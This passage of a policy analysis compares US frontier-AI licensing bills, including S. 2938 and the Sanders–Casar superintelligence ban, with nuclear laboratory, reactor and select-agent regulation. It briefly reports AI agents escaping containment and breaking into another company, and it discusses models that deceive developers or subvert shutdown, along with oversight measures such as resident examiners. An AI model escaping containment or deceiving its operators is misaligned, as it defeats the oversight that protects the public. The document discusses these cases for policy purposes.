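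The bill does not say when a developer has finished participating. A determined Secretary might hold that a company is not "participating" until testing is complete, and the department could then delay a release for months by testing slowly. Developers would challenge this in court and might well win, because the bill gives the Secretary no express power to refuse a release and sets no standard for doing so.

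The fine for breaking either duty or the prohibition is at least $1 million a day. Over a full year, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue would owe at least $365 million, or about 18 per cent of its revenue. That fine is a thousand times what it would owe New York for failing to register. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could presumably fine a larger company more. At the minimum, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose less than 1 per cent of it and might prefer to pay rather than give its weights to the government.

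Some companies would have good reason to be reluctant to share their weights, because every extra copy must be guarded. The department has long experience protecting weapon designs, but a store holding the weights of every American frontier model would be an especially attractive target for foreign spies. Testers could avoid part of this risk by working on the company's own servers. The bill permits this because it allows, but does not require, the Secretary to request the weights.

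The bill leaves the question of licensing for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The plan would also cover ways to monitor AI hardware use automatically. The programme would have to draw up options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

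This order of events answers the objection that officials cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, because they would spend a year or more testing models before anyone asked them to reject one. The plan is reasonable if there is time for it, but someone who expects a catastrophe within two or three years would find it too slow, because Congress would have to pass a second law after reading the Secretary's recommendations.

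Hawley introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's page tracking the bill still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a far stricter bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban some systems, temporarily pause work on a larger group, and require companies to get a licence, called a charter, to work on that larger group after the pause.

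The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, a term whose definition changed while the sponsors were drafting the bill. They announced the plan on 3 September with a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the summary, a system counted as superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counted if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

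The bill sets a higher bar in the first part of the definition. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second part now covers a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment.

Under the summary's wording, a model that only equalled people at law, accounting, programming and medicine could have counted as superintelligence. Under the bill, it would have to surpass them in most fields. The earlier wording would have banned what many researchers call artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person, which several companies say they are trying to build. That wording may have been loose drafting. A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence",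 which is closer to the final version. The summary also didn't specify which humans a system would be compared with. A system can exceed an average adult at most tasks long before it exceeds the best specialist at each.

The higher bar narrows the bill less than it seems to, because a second prohibition applies before a system reaches that bar. The bill defines a "precursor" as a trait that might lead to superintelligence and names six of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. The bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company.

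The first trait on the list is the ability to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because the sponsors say that today's models can hack and automate research.

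The verbs "possess" and "fund" are unusual, because the other proposals are aimed at people who build or release models, or who run the computers. On a plain reading, this bill would also cover an investor who knowingly paid for a banned system and a hobbyist who kept a copy of one on a hard drive. The breadth makes some sense because published weights remain dangerous no matter who made them. But a ban on possession is very hard to enforce once thousands of people have downloaded a file, many of whom would have obtained it lawfully.

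### The pause

According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines the advanced AI systems covered by the pause as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and the state laws. The cluster of 30,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about ten days, and a cluster of 3,000 in a little over three months, so the pause would apply to many companies well behind the frontier. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to require a notice.

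The pause would begin at once and, with no fixed end date, last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who opposed the pause would have a strong reason to fill the department's posts quickly and issue light rules. A Congress that supported it could prolong it by withholding money for staff, and a lawsuit against the rules might also prolong it. The length of the pause would therefore depend largely on politics and very little on whether anybody had learned to make advanced systems safe.

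Supporters would probably accept this. They argue that companies should not keep building systems they admit they may be unable to control, and that the companies once agreed. Sanders's office quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

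The most common objection is that the United States would be pausing without an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause on those terms. The bill would make such agreements a goal of US policy and have the new department work on them with the State Department, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach".

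### The charter

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The charter would be a full licence, held by the company. A firm that resold access to another company's model might need one too, because the requirement covers selling.

The bill combines a licence for the company, the charter, with approval regulation for each model. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and get "final approval" before public deployment. It matters a great deal to companies whether they could start training as soon as they filed a plan or would have to wait for an answer. The word "final" suggests that officials would also give some earlier approval. If they did not, the filing would be a notification, and officials could not block a particular model until release.

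The proposal covers internal deployment more fully than S. 2938 does. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at all stages of their life, supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Removing a capability is in some tension with banning possession of any system that has it. A laboratory that found a forbidden trait would need a period in which it could lawfully keep the model while it tried to train the trait away. Otherwise, its safest legal course would be to delete the model at once, and nobody would learn how the trait had arisen.

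Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the bill would also give the secretary complete access to chartered companies' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. This goes well beyond S. 2938, which lets officials request materials but gives them no stated right to enter a company's premises. With this access, an inspector could look for failures like those at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which documents provided on request might well have left out.

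Many AI companies rent their computers, so the data centre's owner would often be a different firm with other customers in the same building. The charter binds the AI company, which would have to write complete access for inspectors into its contract with the owner, and the other customers might object. ControlAI's separate compute licence avoids this difficulty by applying to the owner directly. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closer than S. 2938 to regulating a laboratory as a place, but it covers the site only through the company that uses it.

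Wilkins also reports that the secretary could adjust the threshold for advanced AI as the technology changed. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the secretary could lower the threshold to keep more capable models from gradually slipping under it. But the secretary could also lower it enough to cover thousands of small firms, or raise it until it covered nobody. S. 2938 guards against this by requiring Congress to approve changes, though that makes them slow.

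### Prison and dissolution

The Sanders–Casar bill has far heavier penalties than any of the other proposals. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins adds that the bill could bar individual employees from the industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The charter is presumably the document that makes a company a legal person, and the company would lose its permission to develop AI along with it.

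Dissolution costs a company's owners about as much as bankruptcy, because in either case the most they can lose is their investment. It therefore does little to close the gap between what a company can pay and what a catastrophe would cost. But the government could dissolve a company for training without a charter before anyone was hurt, whereas liability would bankrupt it only after a disaster.

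According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and disregard it without good reason. That standard suits this field better than intent would, since hardly anybody sets out to build a system that deceives its operators. But it also makes a researcher's job frightening, because nobody can be sure before a training run which abilities the model will have, and everybody at a leading laboratory has heard that the next model may be better at hacking. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who went ahead had disregarded a known risk.

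Employees might test more carefully, as the sponsors want. They might also avoid writing down their worries, because a memo about a possible danger would be evidence that its author knew of the risk. Regulators in other dangerous industries depend on frank internal reports. Protecting staff who promptly report a trait would reduce the problem.

The table compares the licensing proposals with S. 2938 on the points that a drafter has to settle.

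| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | ControlAI plan (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of advanced general-purpose or high-risk models | Makers of "high-concern" systems | Developers, data-centre operators, makers of some applications | Developers of advanced systems | Companies that build or sell advanced AI |
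| What needs permission | Developing such models | High-concern AI work | Training, running large data centres, extending a model's abilities | Nothing, but deployment requires taking part in tests | Advanced AI work after the pause, then each public deployment |
| Threshold | No number | Tiers based on compute and test scores | Based mainly on compute | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, adjustable by the secretary |
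| Authority | New independent body | New federal agency | National AI regulator | Department of Energy | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Main conditions | Risk management, testing, incident reports | Evidence of precautions | Vary by licence | Code, data and weights on request | Plans filed in advance, access to premises and systems |
| Penalty | No amount given | Civil and criminal | Loss of licence | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution, ten-year industry bans |
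| What the rule attaches to | Company | Model | Company, site and application | Developer and model | Company, then each model |

### Licensing the people who check

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House in July 2026, would have the government license outside verifiers, the organisations that check AI developers' safety work. Developers themselves would not need a licence.

Licensing auditing firms would make officials' jobs easier. Judging whether a new model is safe takes rare expertise, but a small agency can judge whether an auditing firm has competent staff, sound methods and no financial stake in the companies it examines. The few frontier developers pay salaries that no government can match, so private firms may find it easier than governments to hire people able to examine the developers' models. Licensing would also settle who is qualified to do the audits required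 by any audit law, including the one Illinois will apply from 2028.

Verifiers could come to depend on the companies they verify. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. Government recognition of the agencies did not prevent this. If AI developers could choose their own verifier, they would have a reason to choose a lenient one, and licensing verifiers would help only if the government revoked the licences of those that passed dangerous models. Having the regulator assign verifiers to developers would solve most of the problem.

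Licensed verifiers also have much more power if a developer needs their certificate before it may train or release a model than if they only report what they find. A certificate requirement gives them a veto, which makes the scheme approval regulation carried out by private firms. A scheme that only requires reporting is still auditing, although the auditors are better.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that favours AI regulation, also stopped short of licensing developers in its August 2026 blueprint. Support for federal rules is therefore much wider than support for licences. Legislators can vote for independent checks on frontier models without giving any official the power to close a laboratory.

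### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills has become law, and all will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

In September the Associated Press considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won the November elections. Wilkins reports that the bill has been gaining support and that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is among those promoting it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day one". Wilkins says it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will join them.

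Even a united party would have to get a bill past President Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a licensing law before 2029 would need either many Republican votes or a change of mind by the president.

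Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In an interview released on 11 November and reported by Reason, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Casar could point to a new estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period that ended in October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

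A shorter bill would be easier to pass but harder to enforce. The full bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so anyone drafting the shorter one would first have to decide how much help from a model makes research prohibited. Companies also do nearly all of this research in-house, so if the shorter bill left out the charter and its inspections, officials would have to rely largely on what the companies chose to tell them.

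## The comparison with national laboratories and other regulated facilities

Supporters of licensing often point out that the American government has controlled dangerous research since the 1940s. It supervises the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, decides who may run a reactor and screens the scientists who work with anthrax. But these arrangements differ widely. The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories and hires the organisations that run them, so most of its power comes from being an owner and a customer. A company that wants to run a reactor needs permission from a regulator with no stake in the plant, which is much closer to what the licensing proposals would mean for OpenAI or Anthropic.

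### How the Department of Energy controls its laboratories

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Federal employees run the National Energy Technology Laboratory. At the other 16, the government owns nearly all of the buildings and equipment, and a university, company or partnership runs the laboratory under contract. This arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to manage Los Alamos for the Manhattan Project.

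The department pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, part of which usually depends on a yearly grade. The contractor needs the department's approval to appoint a laboratory director. The department can write its own safety directives into the contract and can let the contract lapse without having to prove that anyone broke the law.

In February 2014, a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The accident contaminated more than 20 people and closed the repository for almost three years. The Department of Energy cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for the year by about 90 per cent and later put the contract out to bid. The University of California, a partner in the old contractor, was also a partner in the new one. Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so even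 a government that owns one has a limited choice of operators.

The department can also fine contractors who break its nuclear safety regulations, which have the force of law. A non-profit contractor's fines in a year cannot exceed its fee. If a nuclear accident harms the public, the government covers the contractor's liability up to a limit set by law. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a laboratory's operator little reason to be careful, so the department has to rely on supervision.

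### Hazard categories and safety analyses

The department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. In a Category 3 facility, only people close to the accident would be in serious danger. In Category 2, the danger could extend across the site. In Category 1, which consists mainly of large reactors, it could extend beyond the site's boundary.

For most other buildings, the category depends on how much radioactive material is inside. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in Category 3 and 900 grams put it in Category 2. Later revisions raised both figures. If a building holds several materials, the operator divides the quantity of each by its threshold and adds the results. For example, a laboratory might have 6 grams of plutonium-239, which is 0.71 of the Category 3 threshold, and another material at 0.4 of its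 own threshold. The total is 1.11, which puts the laboratory in Category 3 because it is at least 1.

The operator of a facility in any of the three categories must write a documented safety analysis. It describes the building and the work, considers what could go wrong, such as a fire, an earthquake or a dropped container, and lists the controls that would prevent each accident or limit the damage. By the department's standard, a building needs the highest grade of safety equipment if an accident without any controls could give somebody at the site boundary a dose of about 25 rem, roughly 80 years' worth of natural background radiation.

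Work cannot begin until the department has approved the analysis, and for a new facility the department must approve a preliminary version before construction. After approval, the operator can make small changes without asking, unless a change could make an accident more likely or more severe, or could cause a kind of accident that the analysis did not consider. An AI regulator could use a similar rule to avoid reviewing every minor round of fine-tuning, though a developer would find it harder to tell in advance which changes were minor.

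The officials who approve the analysis can refuse it, but they work for the same department that wants the research finished or the weapons delivered.

### The attempt to bring in outside regulators

State governments enforce hazardous-waste law at the laboratories, and New Mexico obtained a settlement worth about $74 million from the department after the drum burst. On nuclear safety, though, the main outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can only give advice. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee the department's nuclear weapons sites. It can investigate and make public recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer publicly but may reject. It cannot fine anybody or close a building. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most private workplaces, generally leaves the safety of the laboratories' contract staff to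 the department.

Until 1974 one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate civilian plants. The weapons sites and national laboratories went to the agency that became the Department of Energy, which continued to regulate itself. As a result, the rules for a reactor depend more on who owns it than on how dangerous it is. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology needs an NRC licence for its 6-megawatt research reactor, while the department itself authorises its 85-megawatt reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

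The Department of Energy's self-regulation lost much of its credibility in the late 1980s, as the public learned how badly some weapons sites had polluted the land around them. In June 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. In 1995, an advisory committee appointed by the department recommended that outside agencies regulate nearly all aspects of safety at the department's nuclear facilities. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary accepted the recommendation the following year and proposed phasing it in.

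The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first tested NRC regulation at three of the department's facilities: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge and a spent-fuel pool at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NRC staff examined each as if it had applied for a licence. One problem was whether the licence should go to the department, which owned the building, or to the contractor that ran it. An AI regulator would face much the same problem with a developer that rents its data centre.

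After the pilots, the NRC thought it could regulate facilities like these with few changes to its rules or to the buildings. The Department of Energy, by then under Bill Richardson, concluded from the same pilots in 1999 that the benefits did not justify the cost and disruption, and dropped the plan. NRC and OSHA inspectors audited ten civilian science laboratories for Congress in the early 2000s, but Congress never transferred the regulatory authority.

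The department reasonably objected that old buildings could be expensive to bring up to commercial standards and that many of its facilities are one of a kind. But it was also judging whether to give up its own power. An AI agency that built or bought frontier models while licensing other developers would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Reactor licences

The NRC licenses private companies and can reject their applications. Under the older of its two main procedures, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. The disadvantage is that a company can spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get the operating licence.

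Since 1989, a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both construction and operation. The NRC settles most questions about the design and the site before construction and attaches a list of inspections and tests to the licence. The company cannot load fuel until it has shown that the finished plant meets every item on the list. The NRC can also certify a standard design once for use at many sites.

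The NRC's combined licence would translate fairly well to a training run. A regulator could approve the developer's plan and a list of tests for the finished model before the developer paid for the run. The developer would then know what it had to prove, and the regulator could not easily add requirements at the end. But the NRC can write such a list because engineers know which measurements show that a reactor is sound, and an AI regulator would need similar knowledge about models.

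The NRC's pace would also be a problem. The Southern Company's nuclear subsidiary applied for a combined licence for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023. Construction trouble caused most of that delay, but the licence alone took nearly four years, long enough for AI developers to go through several generations of models. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, which would still be slow for AI.

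The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country. Each plant must give them free office space and let them go wherever they need to. NRC rules forbid plant employees to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission also limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant, so that they do not grow too close to the staff.

Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where the NRC had resident inspectors, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had wanted the reactor shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the company had persuaded it to wait until February.

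### Permission to handle pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, controls roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Congress first regulated transfers of these agents in 1996, after a man with no legitimate reason to have plague bacteria ordered some by mail. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the law to cover possession.

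About 230 organisations are registered, including universities, companies and government laboratories. The law calls this "registration", but it works as a licence because officials can refuse, suspend or revoke it. Each certificate lasts for up to three years and covers specific agents, work and rooms. The organisation must have plans for safety, security and emergencies, and let inspectors in. A few kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval. Possessing a listed agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison.

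Each person with access also needs approval. The FBI checks for anything that legally bars the person, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. For the most dangerous agents, the employer must also judge whether the person is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble. This screening addresses a real danger, since the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from an army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately. However, a criminal-record check might well have missed this scientist.

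The programme also shows how a law could treat a developer that discovers a forbidden trait in its own model, a problem in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. An unregistered hospital laboratory that finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample stays within the law if it reports the find, keeps the sample secure, and destroys it or passes it to a registered laboratory, normally within seven days. A similar grace period for AI would probably have to be longer, because researchers would want to study the model before deleting it.

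Biosafety levels are a separate system, and mostly guidance. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe four levels in a manual they first issued in 1984. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a sink and basic safety practices. Level 4 is for deadly agents with no vaccine or treatment, and staff handle them in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

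No general federal law requires laboratories to follow the manual. Institutions that receive NIH money for genetic engineering must follow related rules or risk losing it. Under the select agent regulations, laboratories should consider the manual when they write their safety plans. A privately funded laboratory working on an unlisted pathogen may have no federal duty to use the recommended level. The laboratory also assesses the risk itself, usually with advice from its institution's biosafety committee.

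| | Department of Energy nuclear facilities | Power reactors | Select agents | Biosafety levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual owner | Federal government | Power companies | Universities, companies, government | Universities, companies, government |
| Permission needed | Department's approval of the safety analysis | NRC construction and operating permission | Approval of the organisation and of each person with access | None in general |
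| Legal force | Regulations and contract | Law | Law | Guidance, binding through some grants and other rules |
| Who checks | Mainly the department itself | NRC, with resident inspectors | CDC or Department of Agriculture, with FBI screening | Mainly the institution itself |

### How well AI fits

Nuclear regulation relies on hazardous material staying where it is. Plutonium is heavy and radioactive, and if somebody takes a kilogram, the laboratory has a kilogram less, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, or could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes.

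Pathogens are a closer match, because a stolen drop of a culture can be grown into any amount. That is one reason the select agent rules depend so much on checking people. But the rules have a gap when a pathogen can be made from its genetic sequence. In 2017, researchers in Canada revealed that they had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. They did not need a sample of the virus because its sequence was public. Model weights are information from the start, and a thief needs only computers to use them.

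The national laboratories guard information as well as plutonium, since a weapon design can also be copied. They use security clearances, closed networks and criminal law, which most AI researchers would find very restrictive. These measures do not guarantee secrecy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union from wartime Los Alamos, despite its fences, guards and censors.

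A model can also do harm without anyone stealing it. Unlike plutonium, a model can act to escape its containment, as OpenAI's agents did before breaking into another company. A safety analysis for a training run would need to consider accidents in which the model works against the controls. The department's analyses already consider sabotage by people, but engineers have much less experience predicting what a new model will do.

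Training can also be spread over several buildings, as Google did with its largest Gemini model in 2023. If a law required a licence for any site that performed more than 10^26 operations of a training run, a company could avoid needing one by dividing a run of 3 × 10^26 operations equally among four sites, each doing 7.5 × 10^25. The law would therefore have to count the operations in the whole run and apply to the company responsible, with the sites named in the licence.

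Measuring the danger of an AI model is harder still. The operator of a plutonium facility can weigh the material before the facility opens and look up the category. The nearest AI equivalent, compute, is a much rougher guide. The danger also depends on the tools users connect to the model, and can rise after training if they find better ways to use it. Nobody has an equivalent of the 25-rem yardstick for a model that deceives its developer.

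AI also lacks designs that engineers know to be safe. The NRC could certify standard reactors because companies had run similar ones for decades. Developers replace frontier models before they build up a comparable record. The Department of Energy is the better example here because many of its facilities are unique, so their operators have to argue for the safety of each one separately. A developer could make the same kind of argument for its laboratory, although the reviewer would have less science to check it against.

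The small number of sites supports the comparison. The United States has about 94 power reactors, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Their data centres are also hard to hide. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would draw around 40 megawatts with cooling, about as much as 35,000 American homes. The largest AI sites are designed for a gigawatt or more, the output of a large reactor. Researchers already find these sites using satellite photographs, building permits and power contracts.

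Officials could therefore keep a fairly complete list of the sites able to train a frontier model. They would also need records or inspectors to tell whether a site's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because satellite photographs cannot show this. The list would be useful for controlling training but much less useful for recovering a stolen model, because a trained model can run on a small fraction of the hardware, perhaps a single rack, which satellites cannot find.

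The national laboratories are a poor legal precedent for regulating private AI developers. The Department of Energy can change a laboratory's management or research programme because it is the laboratory's owner and customer, but it would need new legislation to do the same to a private developer. It would also find it difficult to buy that control, since its whole budget is about $50 billion a year and the largest technology companies together spend several times as much, mainly on data centres.

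The select agent programme is probably the best precedent. It covers private and public laboratories, deals with a hazard that can be copied, and requires both permission for the organisation and checks on its staff. But few registered laboratories make much money from the agents they hold, and a refusal seldom causes a large financial loss. A company refused permission for a training run could lose billions of dollars and its place in the market, so an AI regulator should expect far more lawsuits and political pressure.

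### A plan that borrows from all of them

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* draws on nearly all of these systems. It names no author or sponsor, but its appeals to national courage make it read like a politician's campaign document. It consists of a hazard scale, examiners inside the companies, and stricter liability for AI used in defence.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the scale with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. They would have six months to publish the hazard levels, the safeguards for each and a plan for putting them into effect. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. The scale is explicitly modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear categories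 and the CDC's biosafety levels.

The framework makes both the nuclear and biosafety systems sound stricter than they are. It describes each nuclear category as having its own required safeguards, but a category mainly determines how thorough the safety analysis must be, and the analysis determines most of the specific controls. It also states that America does not let companies decide for themselves how to handle deadly pathogens. That is true of federally listed pathogens but much less true of others, because the biosafety levels are mostly guidance. If Congress copied the biosafety system exactly, AI companies would assess their own models and choose the level themselves, which is roughly what they do now. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels, introduced in 2023, on the biosafety levels.

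Six months is probably enough to write a first scale for biological and cyber risks, because testers can check whether a model helps with a known task, but it seems very short for loss of control. The agencies could start with something like the nuclear categories and ask whether an accident could spread only within the test system, through the company's network or to outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in would belong in the top category even though the damage was fairly small, so the agencies would also need a measure of severity.

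The second part of the plan would put permanent teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The plan compares these examiners to the officials who supervise large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work in contractors' factories. They would have "full access to facilities and models" and would review safeguards, including those against theft, while a model was being built. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

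Resident examiners suit AI development better than occasional visits do, because the work changes every week. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an examiner who talked to both of the OpenAI teams involved could have connected the warning signs in May with the crash in July. But an examiner at a nuclear plant enforces a licence with written conditions, backed by a regulator that can order a shutdown. The framework does not mention a licence and leaves unclear whether examiners could stop a training run. If they could only report problems, a company in a hurry might hear their concerns and continue anyway. Giving them the power to order a halt would bring the plan close to licensing, although companies would not have to apply for permission.

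The third part would require suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work to assess the risks, have the system tested independently before deployment, and tell the government about known dangers and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings, or misrepresented their systems could be liable for any resulting harm.

At present, a defence contractor can often escape liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A company that hides a known danger already loses this protection, so the change would mainly affect companies that recklessly failed to recognise a danger. This would strengthen the incentive to look for problems, but only in defence work, which the OpenAI break-in did not involve.

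### Regulation, nationalisation and the ground between

Under a licensing law, private owners would keep the company and its profits, and managers would still choose what to build, but the regulator would decide whether they could build it safely enough. Nationalisation would give the state both ownership and the choice of what to build. Private organisations can still do the daily work in a nationalised system, as they do at the national laboratories, which contractors run while Congress and the Department of Energy decide what the research is for.

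S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, spans the regulated-facility and national-laboratory models, since the options it asks the Department of Energy to prepare include nationalisation. Its sponsors mostly present it as ordinary oversight. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Blumenthal describes a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

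Some AI policy researchers use the term "soft nationalisation" for cases where the government gains more and more control over a company's decisions while its shares stay in private hands. The government can do this through measures such as contracts, security rules, officials on the premises, a veto over customers or seats on the board. No single measure amounts to nationalisation, and several are normal in regulated industries, but together they could leave the owners with little to decide. In 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, but left their shares trading. Conversely, owning shares does not necessarily bring control. In 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but took no seat on its board.

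The government has already used some of this power over AI companies without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that required it to seek the government's permission, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim objected that the White House was deciding on AI deployment unilaterally, based on "vibes" instead of clear rules, and warned that Trump's supporters would dislike the same discretion under a Democratic president.

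Several Democratic senators made a similar complaint in a letter released by the office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. Gillibrand said that companies needed "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House", and asked for a durable and standardised framework. A licensing statute could be less intrusive than this case-by-case control if it listed the grounds for refusal and gave companies a right of appeal.

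If a licensing law lets the regulator attach any condition it likes, the regulator can tell a company which customers to serve or which research to drop, and the company will usually obey to keep its licence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes confining examiners to national security to prevent this. But officials can treat many things as national security matters, including who may buy a model and which country its developer hires from, so a statute would have to define the term more narrowly than the framework does.

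## Which work would need a licence

A licensing law must define who needs a licence as carefully as it defines what the regulator may demand. Its drafters must choose what to license, which could be a company, a site, a training run, a model or computing hardware. They must also choose what triggers the requirement, such as a quantity of compute or a sum of money. These choices are separate, so a law could use the size of one training run to decide which companies need a licence, and then license each company for all its frontier work.

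### Five things to license

A company licence covers an organisation, and usually its affiliates, regardless of which models it builds. Officials can set conditions on matters that aren't specific to one model, such as hiring and security. The charter in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a company licence. Revoking a company licence would stop all of the company's frontier work, so officials might hesitate to do it.

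A site licence covers a data centre or laboratory. Inspectors can visit the building, which is hard to hide or move, but its owner may not know what customers are training there. A bill that Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026 would impose a blunter restriction, a moratorium on building new AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Existing data centres could go on training models without a licence.

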